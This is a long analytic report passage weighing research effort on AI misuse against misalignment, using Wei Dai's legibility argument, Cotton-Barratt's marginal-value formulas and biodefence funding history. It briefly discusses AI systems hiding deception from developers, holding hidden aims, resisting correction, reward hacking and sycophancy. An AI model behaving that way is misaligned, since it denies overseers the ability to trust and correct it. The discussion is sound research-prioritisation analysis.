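The gradual and public growth of AI capabilities also counts against Yudkowsky. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines long before any truly dangerous ones, and annoying machines before those. Schneier concludes that people will see new security risks coming well in advance. He had just signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, alongside many leading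 AI scientists, though he then wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements. So by 2023 a respected scientist could worry about AI in public without looking foolish, and this had not required a disaster.

Brooks's point applies directly to hidden aims. If AI systems improve gradually, some should be bad at deceiving people before any are good at it, and the bad ones will get caught. That is a real reason to expect warning, but developers have every reason to train the deception away before they release a model instead of leaving it in place for everyone to study. Outsiders might then see a few early scares followed by several years of models that seem honest, with no easy way to tell whether the problem had been solved or had become harder to see.

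### Wei Dai's case for obscure problems

Visible problems may attract so much effort that extra work on them does harm. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, gives an unusual reason for thinking so in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. He assumes that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share, so leaders may well deploy a system without solving it.

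Suppose an AI company will deploy a powerful system as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. They can see that the system might help terrorists, and safeguards against this will take five years to build. The system also has a subtle flaw that would take eight years to fix, but the leaders don't understand it. They will therefore deploy the system in year five, three years before the work on the flaw is finished. If talented newcomers get the safeguards finished in three years, the company will deploy five years before the work on the flaw is finished. The newcomers will have made a catastrophe more likely by solving a real problem.

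If they had instead convinced the leaders that the flaw was real, the company would have waited until year eight and solved both problems. This is why Wei Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks it above working on the problem directly, because leaders may never deploy even a correct solution if they don't understand why they need it. He thinks illegible problems are probably also more neglected, since whatever confuses leaders is likely to confuse researchers and funders.

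The idea came to him when he wondered why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised he had really wanted them to work on problems the companies couldn't yet see.

Wei Dai's argument implies that once researchers have convinced company leaders that their problem is real, further work on it may start to do harm if other illegible problems remain. He thinks the researchers should then move to another problem, although their expertise, funding and reputation will all be tied to the old one.

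### Do leaders really wait?

Many readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of a problem they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another compared AI to other software that companies run on their own servers, which they often release early because users will find the faults and the companies can fix them with an update.

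If the company in the example would deploy in year four anyway, finishing the safeguards in year three doesn't speed up deployment, but it does mean the system can't help terrorists when it arrives. A reader made the same point about Carlsmith's new job, which involved the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model because that document was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the world would get equally powerful AI at the same time, but with worse instructions.

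Wei Dai replied that his argument still works if one replaces "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment". It does, but it then covers far fewer problems. Many legible problems don't hold up deployment, and the argument gives no reason to value work on those any less. Work on a legible problem can even slow deployment. For example, if researchers keep breaking every defence against jailbreaks, regulators have a reason to be more careful.

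Wei Dai acknowledges that legibility is also a matter of degree. Many problems are clear to safety researchers, vague to company leaders and unknown to voters. One reader suggested that trying to solve such a problem may be a good way to make people understand it. For example, a researcher who builds a small model with a hidden aim and then fails to remove it has made some progress towards a solution, and also has a demonstration to show ministers.

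Some obscure problems may also be out of reach until people have solved easier ones. Wei Dai attributes a reply of this kind to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Almost everyone can see the need to make today's models behave, while fewer people see the need for alignment methods that will still work on systems more capable than their human supervisors. But researchers who train today's models using people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) may gain the knowledge and skills they need for the harder task. Wei Dai would ask whether some even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

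One of his readers worried instead that human feedback makes the illegible problems worse. A model that learns from people's ratings learns to produce whatever the raters like, including errors they can't detect. If that is right, work on the easy problem does little to help solve the hard one. But this objection applies to only one training method, and others might avoid the problem.

The reply most relevant to future effort is about timing. A reader compared Wei Dai's view with a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). On the reader's interpretation, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies don't understand yet but will by the time they deploy transformative AI. He can then do the research early, and the companies will want it when they need it. Wei Dai is more pessimistic, because he expects many philosophical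 problems to be just as obscure at deployment, so finished research on them would go unused.

They disagree about how well companies will understand particular problems in the future, and both could be right about different problems. Suppose companies will understand a problem in 2029 and need three years to solve it, but will deploy in 2030. Early research on that problem is then extremely valuable, and little persuasion is necessary. If companies will never understand the problem on their own, persuasion has to come first. Work is least useful on problems that companies already understand and have time to solve.

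There is also reason to distrust a preference for obscure problems. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Suppose ten threats each look 10% likely to be catastrophic at first glance, and only one is. Careful study will clear most of the threats that people can study. The threats that nobody can study will stay at 10% and come to look like the worst. A problem may therefore be illegible because leaders have a blind spot, or because there is little real danger to find. One of Wei Dai's critics suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and asked for an example of an obscure problem that had later become obviously important.

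### Legible misalignment and illegible misuse

Misuse seems more legible than misalignment, at least when an ordinary terrorist asks a chatbot for help. Every developer can see that danger, and Wei Dai lists help with bioweapons among the most legible problems for most AI companies. One reader of his essay came away slightly less concerned with protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. That seems reasonable where the attacker is of this kind.

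But the same list includes a model that says it wants to cause human extinction, which would be a sign of misalignment. No company wants to sell a product that says such things. Reward hacking and sycophancy are also forms of misalignment that developers can measure. The cheap AI agents in Anthropic's experiment were already reducing both in small models.

But some misuse is hard for the authorities to see, or easy for them to overlook. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, says that people usually discuss bioweapons as something terrorists might build with openly released AI, although armed forces have probably built most of the worst ones. He proposes dividing the risks differently because both misuse and misalignment vary radically depending on who is involved. The police and intelligence services that are supposed to prevent misuse work for the government, so they are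 unlikely to stop it from using AI to build such a weapon or to make itself impossible to remove from power. Another of Wei Dai's readers listed political inconvenience as a source of illegibility, which fits this case well.

Most alignment researchers may not be working on the most obscure misalignment problems. Wei Dai thinks that MIRI concentrates too much on a single danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, which its staff understand very well. If MIRI convinced politicians of that danger and somebody then found a way to prevent it, the politicians would see no further reason for caution, even though other problems would remain. Many of the problems he has in mind are philosophical, such as how an AI system should act when people are deeply mistaken about morality. One critic answered that most such questions can wait until after AGI, as long as people can still correct the system. The problem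 of hidden aims can't wait, because a system that has them might not let anyone correct it.

The argument about future effort favours some work on each side. A researcher could spend a year either making chatbots less sycophantic, which is work on misalignment, or finding ways to stop a company's executives from secretly using its best model to gain political power, which is work on misuse. Developers have a reason to reduce sycophancy anyway, because users complain about it. Employees might not notice the executives' plot, and no police force is looking for it. Here the argument favours the work on misuse, although people usually give it as a reason to work on misalignment.

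## How does expected future effort change the comparison?

If governments are going to put a lot of effort into preventing misuse anyway, an extra year of work on it is worth less. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a way to estimate how much less. The paper compares risks that might arrive at different times, but the same method works for misuse and misalignment.

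### What one more year of work is worth

The method is for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. Someone could estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but not what it would take to build an economical fusion reactor. For problems like the reactor, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the uncertainty roughly evenly over the plausible orders of magnitude. Suppose a problem will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. The first 1,000 researcher-years then give a one in three chance of success. Raising the chance to two in three takes another 9,000, and making success certain takes another 90,000.

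This is the logarithmic curve that 80,000 Hours assumes, now with a reason behind it. If r is the total effort, and x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, then

chance of success = ln(r ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve, 1 ÷ (r × ln(y ÷ x)). In the example, ln(y ÷ x) is about 6.9, so one more year on top of 1,000 raises the chance of success by 1 in 6,900, and one more on top of 10,000 raises it by 1 in 69,000. The width of the range matters much less than r. If the difficulty could span six factors of ten instead of three, the extra year would still be worth half as much. Cotton-Barratt therefore leaves the width out when he compares two problems and treats one more unit of effort as worth about 1/r.

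The total effort on a problem has to include work done later. If the problem needs 900 researcher-years and other people will supply 1,000 in time, an extra researcher-year in 2026 doesn't change whether it gets solved. The extra year matters only if the total would otherwise fall just short, and the larger the total, the less likely that is.

To compare two risks, A and B, Cotton-Barratt adds two more factors:

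v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

Here v is the value of one more unit of work, and p is the chance that people will have to face the risk. The factor n is how relevant today's work will be when they do, and it is included because people foresee the distant future poorly. The total r is the effort spent on the risk before the deadline, weighted by its relevance, in the futures where the risk turns out to be real.

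Cotton-Barratt used the formula to ask whether AI safety researchers in 2015 should prepare for human-level AI within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years. The median guesses from a few of his colleagues were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that safety would receive ten times as much total effort if AI came late. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so on these guesses a year of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as a year of work on late AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

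That figure is very uncertain. Eight people estimated the probabilities, and only five estimated each of the other ratios. Their guesses about total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, which moves the answer from about 0.5 to about 10 even if the other medians stay the same. Cotton-Barratt thought the estimates gave solid reason to think that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other, so an unusually good project on one could easily beat an ordinary project on the other. He also took them as a weak reason to put more effort into early AI, which he suspected was getting too little. The probability ratio is also out of date. Ord's current median of 2038 for transformative AI is close to the 2035 boundary between Cotton-Barratt's two periods, which would put that ratio nearer 1 than 0.22.

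### Work that attracts more work

The formula assumes that other people will contribute the same amount whatever the person choosing does. Cotton-Barratt calls this assumption "unresponsive funding" and says it can fail in either direction. Good early work may show others that a field is worth joining, or others may put their money elsewhere because they see that the best opportunities are taken. He guesses that extra work has little effect on other funders at first, might attract them after a while, and might eventually displace them.

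In his 2015 report he therefore also tried the opposite extreme, in which all growth in a field comes from work already done there. If people have put 100 researcher-years into a problem so far, one more raises the total by 1%, and the total stays 1% higher than it would have been at every later date. On a logarithmic curve, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the final total is 1,000 or 100,000. The final total therefore drops out, and what matters is h, the effort up to now:

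v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × h(B)/h(A)

The median guess was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this estimate, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI, whereas the earlier answer favored early AI.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two. The growth version is too favorable to late AI because it assumes a field keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, whereas real fields level off. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, one person today would become 2.6 to 9.3 people after ten years if existing members caused all of the growth, but some of the newcomers would have joined anyway.

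Whether to compare the problems by the total effort they receive now or by the total expected later depends on why the later effort arrives. If it will arrive regardless of today's work, the future total determines how valuable a year of work is today. The present total is the better guide if today's work causes the later effort.

Present spending can also be the better guide when a problem has no deadline. AI-assisted fraud does damage every year, and people will presumably get better at preventing it eventually, so the main benefit of extra work is getting better defences sooner. If the field is spending $1 billion a year when it finds those defences, an extra $10 million brings them forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. Extra money brings success forward most if success comes soon, while budgets are still small. Cotton-Barratt shows that if budgets grow steadily and the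 problem's difficulty is unknown, the value of extra money depends roughly on today's annual budget. This wouldn't apply to a pandemic that a terrorist starts with AI, because a defence that comes a year late is useless.

### Misuse and misalignment with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented only to show how the method works. Suppose people have so far put 100 researcher-years into misuse and 200 into misalignment. Suppose also that the two risks are equally likely and equally bad, and that today's work is equally relevant to both. Someone who counts only present effort will compare 1/100 with 1/200 and conclude that work on misuse is worth twice as much.

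Now suppose that by the time people need solutions, the totals will have reached 1,000 for misuse and 500 for misalignment. If the later effort will happen whether or not someone adds a year now, that extra year is worth 0.001 on misuse and 0.002 on misalignment, so working on misalignment is now twice as valuable.

But if extra work attracts later effort, an extra year on misuse can be worth more than one on misalignment. Effort on misuse is going to grow tenfold, so if earlier work causes all of that growth, one extra year today becomes ten and is worth 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Effort on misalignment is going to grow by a factor of 2.5, so on the same assumption one extra year is worth 2.5 × 0.002 = 0.005.

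| Where extra work attracts later effort | One more year on misuse | One more year on misalignment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.001 | 0.002 | Misalignment, by 2 times |
| Both problems | 0.010 | 0.005 | Misuse, by 2 times |
| Misalignment only | 0.001 | 0.005 | Misalignment, by 5 times |
| Misuse only | 0.010 | 0.002 | Misuse, by 5 times |

People who expect mainstream actors to deal with misuse usually assume that only misalignment work leads others to work on the same problem. They expect attacks to bring in the security agencies whatever researchers do, while new people take up misalignment mostly because somebody persuaded them to. If that is right, their case for working on misalignment is even stronger than the forecast totals imply.

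The answer also depends on the project. Someone who spends a year improving one company's filters against questions about pathogens will probably attract nobody else to the problem, but showing ministers how much a chatbot helps a novice might bring in a whole agency. In that case, the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth.

The opposite worry is displacement, where a researcher's progress on misuse leads a government to spend less on it. The money saved can then go to something else. In Cotton-Barratt's example of a malaria vaccine, he might count each dollar that other funders save as worth 80 cents, because they will probably spend it on something useful. He thinks savings like these rarely change an answer by more than a factor of two. Somebody who cares mainly about AI catastrophe should count them for less, since a government that saves money on biosecurity may well spend it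 on something unrelated, such as roads.

### How sure does the forecast have to be?

Nobody knows whether the mainstream help will come. We can return to the case where later effort comes regardless, with the same invented totals, and now assume a 20% chance that misuse stays at 100.

The obvious shortcut is to average the totals first. The average for misuse is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 820, and 1/820 is about 0.0012, which leaves misalignment well ahead at 0.002. But this is a mistake, because an extra year is worth ten times as much in the future where the help never comes. As Cotton-Barratt points out, the right quantity is the average of 1/r:

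0.8 × 1/1,000 + 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.0028

So misuse is ahead again, even though the forecast is 80% likely to be right. The two problems tie when the chance q that help fails to come satisfies

q/100 + (1 − q)/1,000 = 1/500

which gives q = 1/9. Anyone who prefers misalignment because of this forecast has to be about 89% sure of it.

Even if misuse were going to attract 10,000 researcher-years instead of 1,000, the average would still be 0.00208, because nearly all of it comes from the 20% chance that misuse gets no help. With these numbers, if that chance is 20% or more, misalignment can't come out ahead, however much help misuse gets in the other futures.

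The forecast for misalignment is uncertain too. If there is also a 20% chance that misalignment stays at 200, an extra year on it is worth 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0026, almost the same as an extra year on misuse. Both forecasts could easily fail because AI progresses too fast for anyone to respond. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027. Forethought expects no major US government investment in AI safety research and no binding international agreements before transformative AI arrives in that scenario, so neither problem would get much more effort than it has now.

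Forethought thinks the possibility of fast progress should influence researchers more than funders. An experienced researcher can start work tomorrow, but a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028, because it takes time to set up new organisations and train new staff. Forethought therefore recommends that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover concentrate on early scenarios, and that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. So the researcher at the start of this report, who has one year, should give present totals more weight than the funder, who has one grant.

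It also matters which futures the 20% refers to. Cotton-Barratt's r is the effort in futures where people have to face the risk, and sometimes help doesn't arrive because there is little to respond to. Suppose misuse is only half as likely to become dangerous in the futures without help. The chance of no help, given that misuse is dangerous, is then 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one in nine, and the two problems tie exactly. But if the first serious misuse of AI is a pandemic, with no smaller attacks beforehand to alarm anyone, the most dangerous futures will also be the ones where help hasn't arrived.

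### If returns aren't logarithmic

The example depends on logarithmic returns. The EA Forum post *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that scores for scale, tractability and neglectedness can't be used to estimate the value of future work without also assuming a shape for the returns curve.

Returns may diminish faster than this. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes research where a few lines of inquiry are far more promising than the rest. Researchers who can identify those lines will pursue them first, and later work will bring them only slightly closer to the limit of what the research can achieve. If the value of an extra year falls with the square of total effort, the break-even chance in the example drops from one in nine to one in 33, because joining a nearly empty field becomes much more valuable. If the value falls only with the square root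 of total effort, the break-even chance rises to about 19%.

Some work on misuse fits neither pattern because, like giving every child a laptop, it repeats a known task at a cost that somebody could estimate. Once biologists know how to check a DNA order for dangerous sequences, the same check can be applied to every order in the world. An extra dollar then buys about as much protection as the last one until every company checks its orders, after which it buys none. The forecast of future effort is therefore decisive for this kind of work, because if governments are going to pay for all of it, a donor can only make it happen sooner.

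Small differences in the other estimates would also change the result. If there is a 20% chance that only misuse fails to get help, the figure for misuse is 0.0028 and the figure for misalignment is 0.002. The two would be equal if misalignment were 1.4 times as likely to need addressing, and few people can estimate the chance of either catastrophe to within a factor of 1.4.

### If everyone leaves misuse to someone else

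A forecast can also fail because people act on it. Suppose the 900 researcher-years that misuse is forecast to gain will come from nine organisations with 100 each, and all nine read the forecast. If one switches to misalignment, the totals become 900 for misuse and 600 for misalignment. Misalignment is still more neglected, so the switch was sensible. If a second switches, the totals become 800 and 700. If a third switches, they become 700 and 800, and misuse is now the more neglected problem. If all nine switch, misuse has 100 and misalignment has 1,400, and an extra researcher-year on misuse is worth 14 times as much as one on misalignment.

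Police forces are unlikely to drop a problem because they expect others to work on it. Detectives don't choose their cases by marginal value, and they won't stop investigating a poisoning because a foundation has started to fund work on poisons. Foundations and researchers who do choose by marginal value are much more likely to drop a problem for this reason, because there are few of them and they read the same essays. It is therefore safe to count on future effort only from people who will do the work whether or not they expect others to do it.

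One remedy is for funders to share their plans, or to decide in turn so that each can see what earlier funders chose. Another is to ask how a whole community should divide its effort instead of where one more person should go. Take the case where misuse has a 20% chance of staying at 100 researcher-years and misalignment will certainly reach 500. If a group of funders has 100 more researcher-years to allocate, the first few are worth more on misuse, but that advantage shrinks as more of them go to misuse. An extra year is worth the same on both once about 73 have gone to misuse and 27 to misalignment. If each member instead worked out the best use of a single year and all of them acted at once, they would put all 100 into misuse.

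### Effort that misses the target

The totals so far treat every researcher-year as equally useful. If the 900 researcher-years added to misuse come mostly from detectives who don't know how to protect a model's weights, they should count for less. If each counts for a tenth of a year, the effective total for misuse is 190, and misuse is much more neglected than misalignment at 500. The two totals are equal when each of the 900 is worth about 44% of a year of work by someone already working on the problem.

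But the same scepticism applies to misalignment, which gains 300 researcher-years in the example. Some of these might come from AI agents that improve benchmark scores without finding any hidden aims. If newcomers to both problems are equally inefficient, misalignment remains more neglected than misuse unless each newcomer contributes less than a sixth as much as an existing researcher. Discounting only the government's effort, or only the AI labour, can make either problem look more neglected.

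Expected government effort may deserve a smaller discount for misuse than for misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse depends more on how society works, such as who has access to powerful AI and how closely others monitor them. Governments know how to license people, inspect companies and watch suspects, but these methods won't stop a misaligned system that is already loose and powerful enough to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for cases where people hand over control gradually, since institutions would then have time to act.

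Estimates of future effort should also discount money that arrives faster than anyone can use it. If a government triples its alignment budget a year before transformative AI, the money may mostly raise the salaries of people who already do the work. Judged by the budget, misalignment would look a third as neglected, even though the amount of useful research had hardly changed.

### When better alignment makes misuse easier

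The comparison has also treated misuse and misalignment as separate problems, although better alignment can make misuse easier. A dictator who wants AI to run his secret police must first solve much of the alignment problem or rely on someone else to solve it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training on human feedback, which makes a model more helpful and honest, also makes it more useful to someone who wants to hurt people. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can train it further can cheaply undo most of this. The developers themselves are best placed to do so, along with any government that can force them to cooperate.

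Governments already use alignment methods for their own purposes. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects examples of censorship and manipulation. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Other developers use the same method to stop a model explaining how to build a bomb. Censorship is much less severe than the catastrophes this report mostly covers, but it shows that a technique for controlling a model works equally well for people with bad intentions.

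In the invented example with totals of 1,000 and 500, a year on misalignment is worth twice as much as a year on misuse. That advantage disappears if the year's work raises the risk of misuse by half as much as it lowers the risk of misalignment. Nobody has measured this side effect, and it must vary widely between projects. It is probably large when researchers teach a model to follow instructions more exactly and probably small when they check whether a model has hidden aims, though a developer who finds and removes such aims will have a more obedient system.

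The forecasts also affect each other. If cheap AI labour solves most of the alignment problem, more powerful systems will do what their owners want, and p for misuse will rise. Someone who leaves misalignment to others, expecting them to solve it, should therefore worry more about misuse than before.

Even without side effects, the value of reducing one risk depends on the size of the other, because a good outcome requires avoiding both. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has an independent 30% chance. Cutting the misuse risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.9 points, because misalignment would still cause a catastrophe in a tenth of the cases where misuse was prevented. Cutting the misalignment risk by one point raises it by only 0.7 points. Forethought similarly multiplies any reduction in the risk of an AI takeover by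 how good the future would be without a takeover, which depends partly on whether a small group of people uses AI to seize power.

Some work helps with both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. They see no clear reason why such measures would reduce one risk by increasing the other. In the example, a year of work fully relevant to both problems is worth 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003, more than a year on either alone. Even if the work is only 70% as relevant to each, it is worth 0.0021, slightly more than the 0.002 from a year spent entirely on misalignment.

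## Do visible harms bring lasting protection against misuse?

People who expect mainstream actors to deal with misuse are assuming that governments will respond to visible harm and keep responding until the worst danger has passed. Their forecast can be wrong even if the first year's budget is large, because the money may run out before the next attack or may mostly help the victims of the last one.

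### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, counted 22 cases and five deaths. That is tiny for a biological attack, which made it close to an ideal warning. It was deliberate and frightening, and it left time to prepare for something worse.

US federal funding for defense against biological weapons rose almost immediately after the 2001 anthrax letters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) adds up civilian and military budgets related to biological weapons across 11 federal departments and agencies. The total rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $5.0 billion in 2002, and reached $9.5 billion in 2005. About $2.5 billion of the 2005 total was a single payment into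 Project BioShield, which Congress had created the year before to buy drugs and vaccines. But even in 2007, with no such payment, the total was $6.2 billion, nearly five times the 2001 total.

The spending also lasted. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, tracked the civilian part of it for over a decade. Excluding BioShield, it stayed between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion every year from 2006 to 2013. These totals aren't adjusted for inflation, so their real value slipped, and some programmes shrank a lot. The budget proposed for 2014 would have left grants for state and local preparedness 30% below their 2002 level, and a programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies 46% below its 2006 level.

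Congress also wrote the effort into law with a general act on preparedness for pandemics and other health emergencies. It passed the act in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency created to develop countermeasures, had supported 110 federal approvals and clearances of medical products by March 2026.

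The anthrax letters are good evidence that a small attack can produce a large response that lasts for decades, but much weaker evidence that the response will stop the next attacker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of the money since 2001 had gone to preventing states or terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. A speaker quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* gave a higher share, about 3% just after the attacks and 7% by 2008, when it was roughly back to its level before the attacks. The two counts must use different definitions of "prevention". On either count, more than 90% of the money went to other things, mainly research, drugs, vaccines, detection and hospital readiness.

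All of that can save lives, but only after somebody has released a pathogen. Stockpiled anthrax antibiotics don't stop an AI model from coaching a terrorist, and they don't cure a disease caused by an engineered virus. Someone estimating future effort on AI misuse who counted the whole $6.2 billion for 2007 would have overstated the part aimed at stopping attackers by a factor of between 14 and 50.

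Sell and Watson found something similar when they sorted programmes by purpose. Of the $78.8 billion that the government spent or budgeted from 2001 to 2014, only $13.9 billion went to programmes with no aim besides biodefence. The rest also served ordinary medicine, public health or disaster response. This may be one reason the spending survived, since a laboratory that studies both anthrax and influenza has more supporters in Congress than one that studies anthrax alone. It also means that the $78.8 billion total overstates the effort against bioterrorism in particular. In *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, Watson and Watson (2017) put all federal health security spending at about $12.9 billion and classed around 13% of it, or $1.7 billion, as directed at bioterrorism. They also warned that many health security programmes had lost significant funding over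 the previous decade.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on this case is that the letters arrived within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, when Congress was ready to fund almost anything that promised to stop terrorists. Nobody knows what response 22 cases of anthrax would have prompted in a quieter year.

### After COVID-19

COVID-19 killed millions of people and, by one estimate, cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If the size of the harm determined the size and length of the response, pandemic preparedness should now be among the best-funded causes.

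Governments spent heavily during the emergency. *Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) traced international payments for health security and found over $65 billion for the response to COVID-19 from 2019 to 2022, compared with $23 million for the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But the money for building countries' capacity to prevent, detect and respond to future outbreaks kept going to much the same places and purposes as before, except that immunisation's share rose from 15% in 2021 to 40% in 2022. The study found no increase during the pandemic in investment in training or deploying health workers, though this was a known weakness.

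They couldn't include countries' domestic spending, so their figures miss a lot. Estimates of preparedness aid also vary so widely with the definition that they can support calling the field either crowded or neglected. Robertson and colleagues counted more than $165 billion for preparedness and capacity-building over seven years, while Think Global Health's *Avoiding health spending panic and neglect* gives $6.5 billion of aid for pandemic preparedness over three decades.

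In 2021 a panel convened by the G20 group of large economies called for an extra $15 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, including $10 billion through a new fund. The World Bank launched the Pandemic Fund in November 2022, nearly three years after COVID-19 appeared. The fund has since awarded $1.4 billion over three rounds of grants, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. That is about seven weeks' worth of the $10 billion a year the panel wanted. The panel later met again and concluded in *Closing the Deal* (G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2025) that the world had become distracted and was perhaps more vulnerable to new biological threats than in 2020.

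The panel's arithmetic is hard to dismiss, even if one discounts its view of what is enough because the panel exists to ask for money. It cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost more than $700 billion a year on average. If that is right, spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself by reducing those losses by about 2%.

Health aid in general rose and fell quickly. Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030*, found that it peaked at $80.3 billion in 2021, was already falling back towards its earlier level by 2023, and would drop to about $38.4 billion in 2025, roughly its 2009 level. Most of that money pays for things like HIV treatment and childhood vaccines. The recent drop comes mainly from the United States' decision to cut foreign aid, which had little to do with anyone's view of pandemic risk. A forecast of future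 effort also has to allow for cuts like this.

The American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022) reported that the Biden administration asked Congress in October 2022 for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. The administration's budget request for 2024 included $20 billion over five years, and Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024) described it as still asking for funding.

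By contrast, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that leads on health emergencies, proposes in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* to cut BARDA's budget line from $1,050 million to $654 million. About $105 million of the reduction only moves salaries to another line, so the real cut would be around 28%. The request would also end $240 million a year in grants to the hospital preparedness programme, which had already shrunk greatly by 2014. Congress may reject these cuts, as it often does.

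The same agency estimates that the country needs far more. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the cost of developing and stockpiling countermeasures at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, about twice what flat funding would supply, and states that appropriations "have never been sufficient to meet all PHEMCE requirements" (PHEMCE is the group of agencies responsible). An agency's estimate of its own needs, made without regard to competing priorities, will always be high. Although the field is still underfunded by its own standards a generation after the anthrax letters, the health department received $6.7 billion for this work in 2025, far more than is spent on AI safety.

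Five deaths from anthrax led to a durable programme, yet a pandemic that killed millions led to a surge that faded in about three years. The comparison isn't exact, because much of the evidence on COVID-19 concerns foreign aid, which has few defenders at home. Governments may also respond more persistently to an enemy than to a virus that nobody released on purpose. That would favour the forecast, because misuse is always deliberate.

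### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using data from the 3,141 US counties and similar areas for the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. They then checked whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections.

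Voters rewarded disaster relief but on average didn't respond to preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over time. The government spent accordingly, with federal agencies putting about thirty times as much into relief as into preparedness between 1985 and 2010 (Bechtel and Mannino 2021, *Ready When the Big One Comes?*).

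Healy and Malhotra suggest several explanations. A relief cheque goes to a particular household, while a flood wall protects everyone a little. Television crews film rescues but rarely drainage works. The benefits of prevention may come years later, under a different president. And nobody can see the damage that the wall prevented. That last explanation applies at least as strongly to misuse. Hospitals are grateful to a minister who compensates them after a cyberattack, but a minister whose rules discouraged the attackers can't show that they would otherwise have attacked.

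Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who had lived through a disaster didn't favour preparedness any more than others did, whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on records of where disasters had struck. Patient people favoured preparedness more than less patient people did.

However, information increased support for prevention. In one experiment, Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and varied its cost between $2 million and $14 million. Support rose when the dam was cheaper, and in another experiment it rose when people learned how effective prevention is. The effects were similar for supporters of both parties. For someone choosing what to work on, this suggests that people don't learn the right lesson from a disaster alone. Somebody has to work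 out which protections are worth having and tell people, ideally before the disaster.

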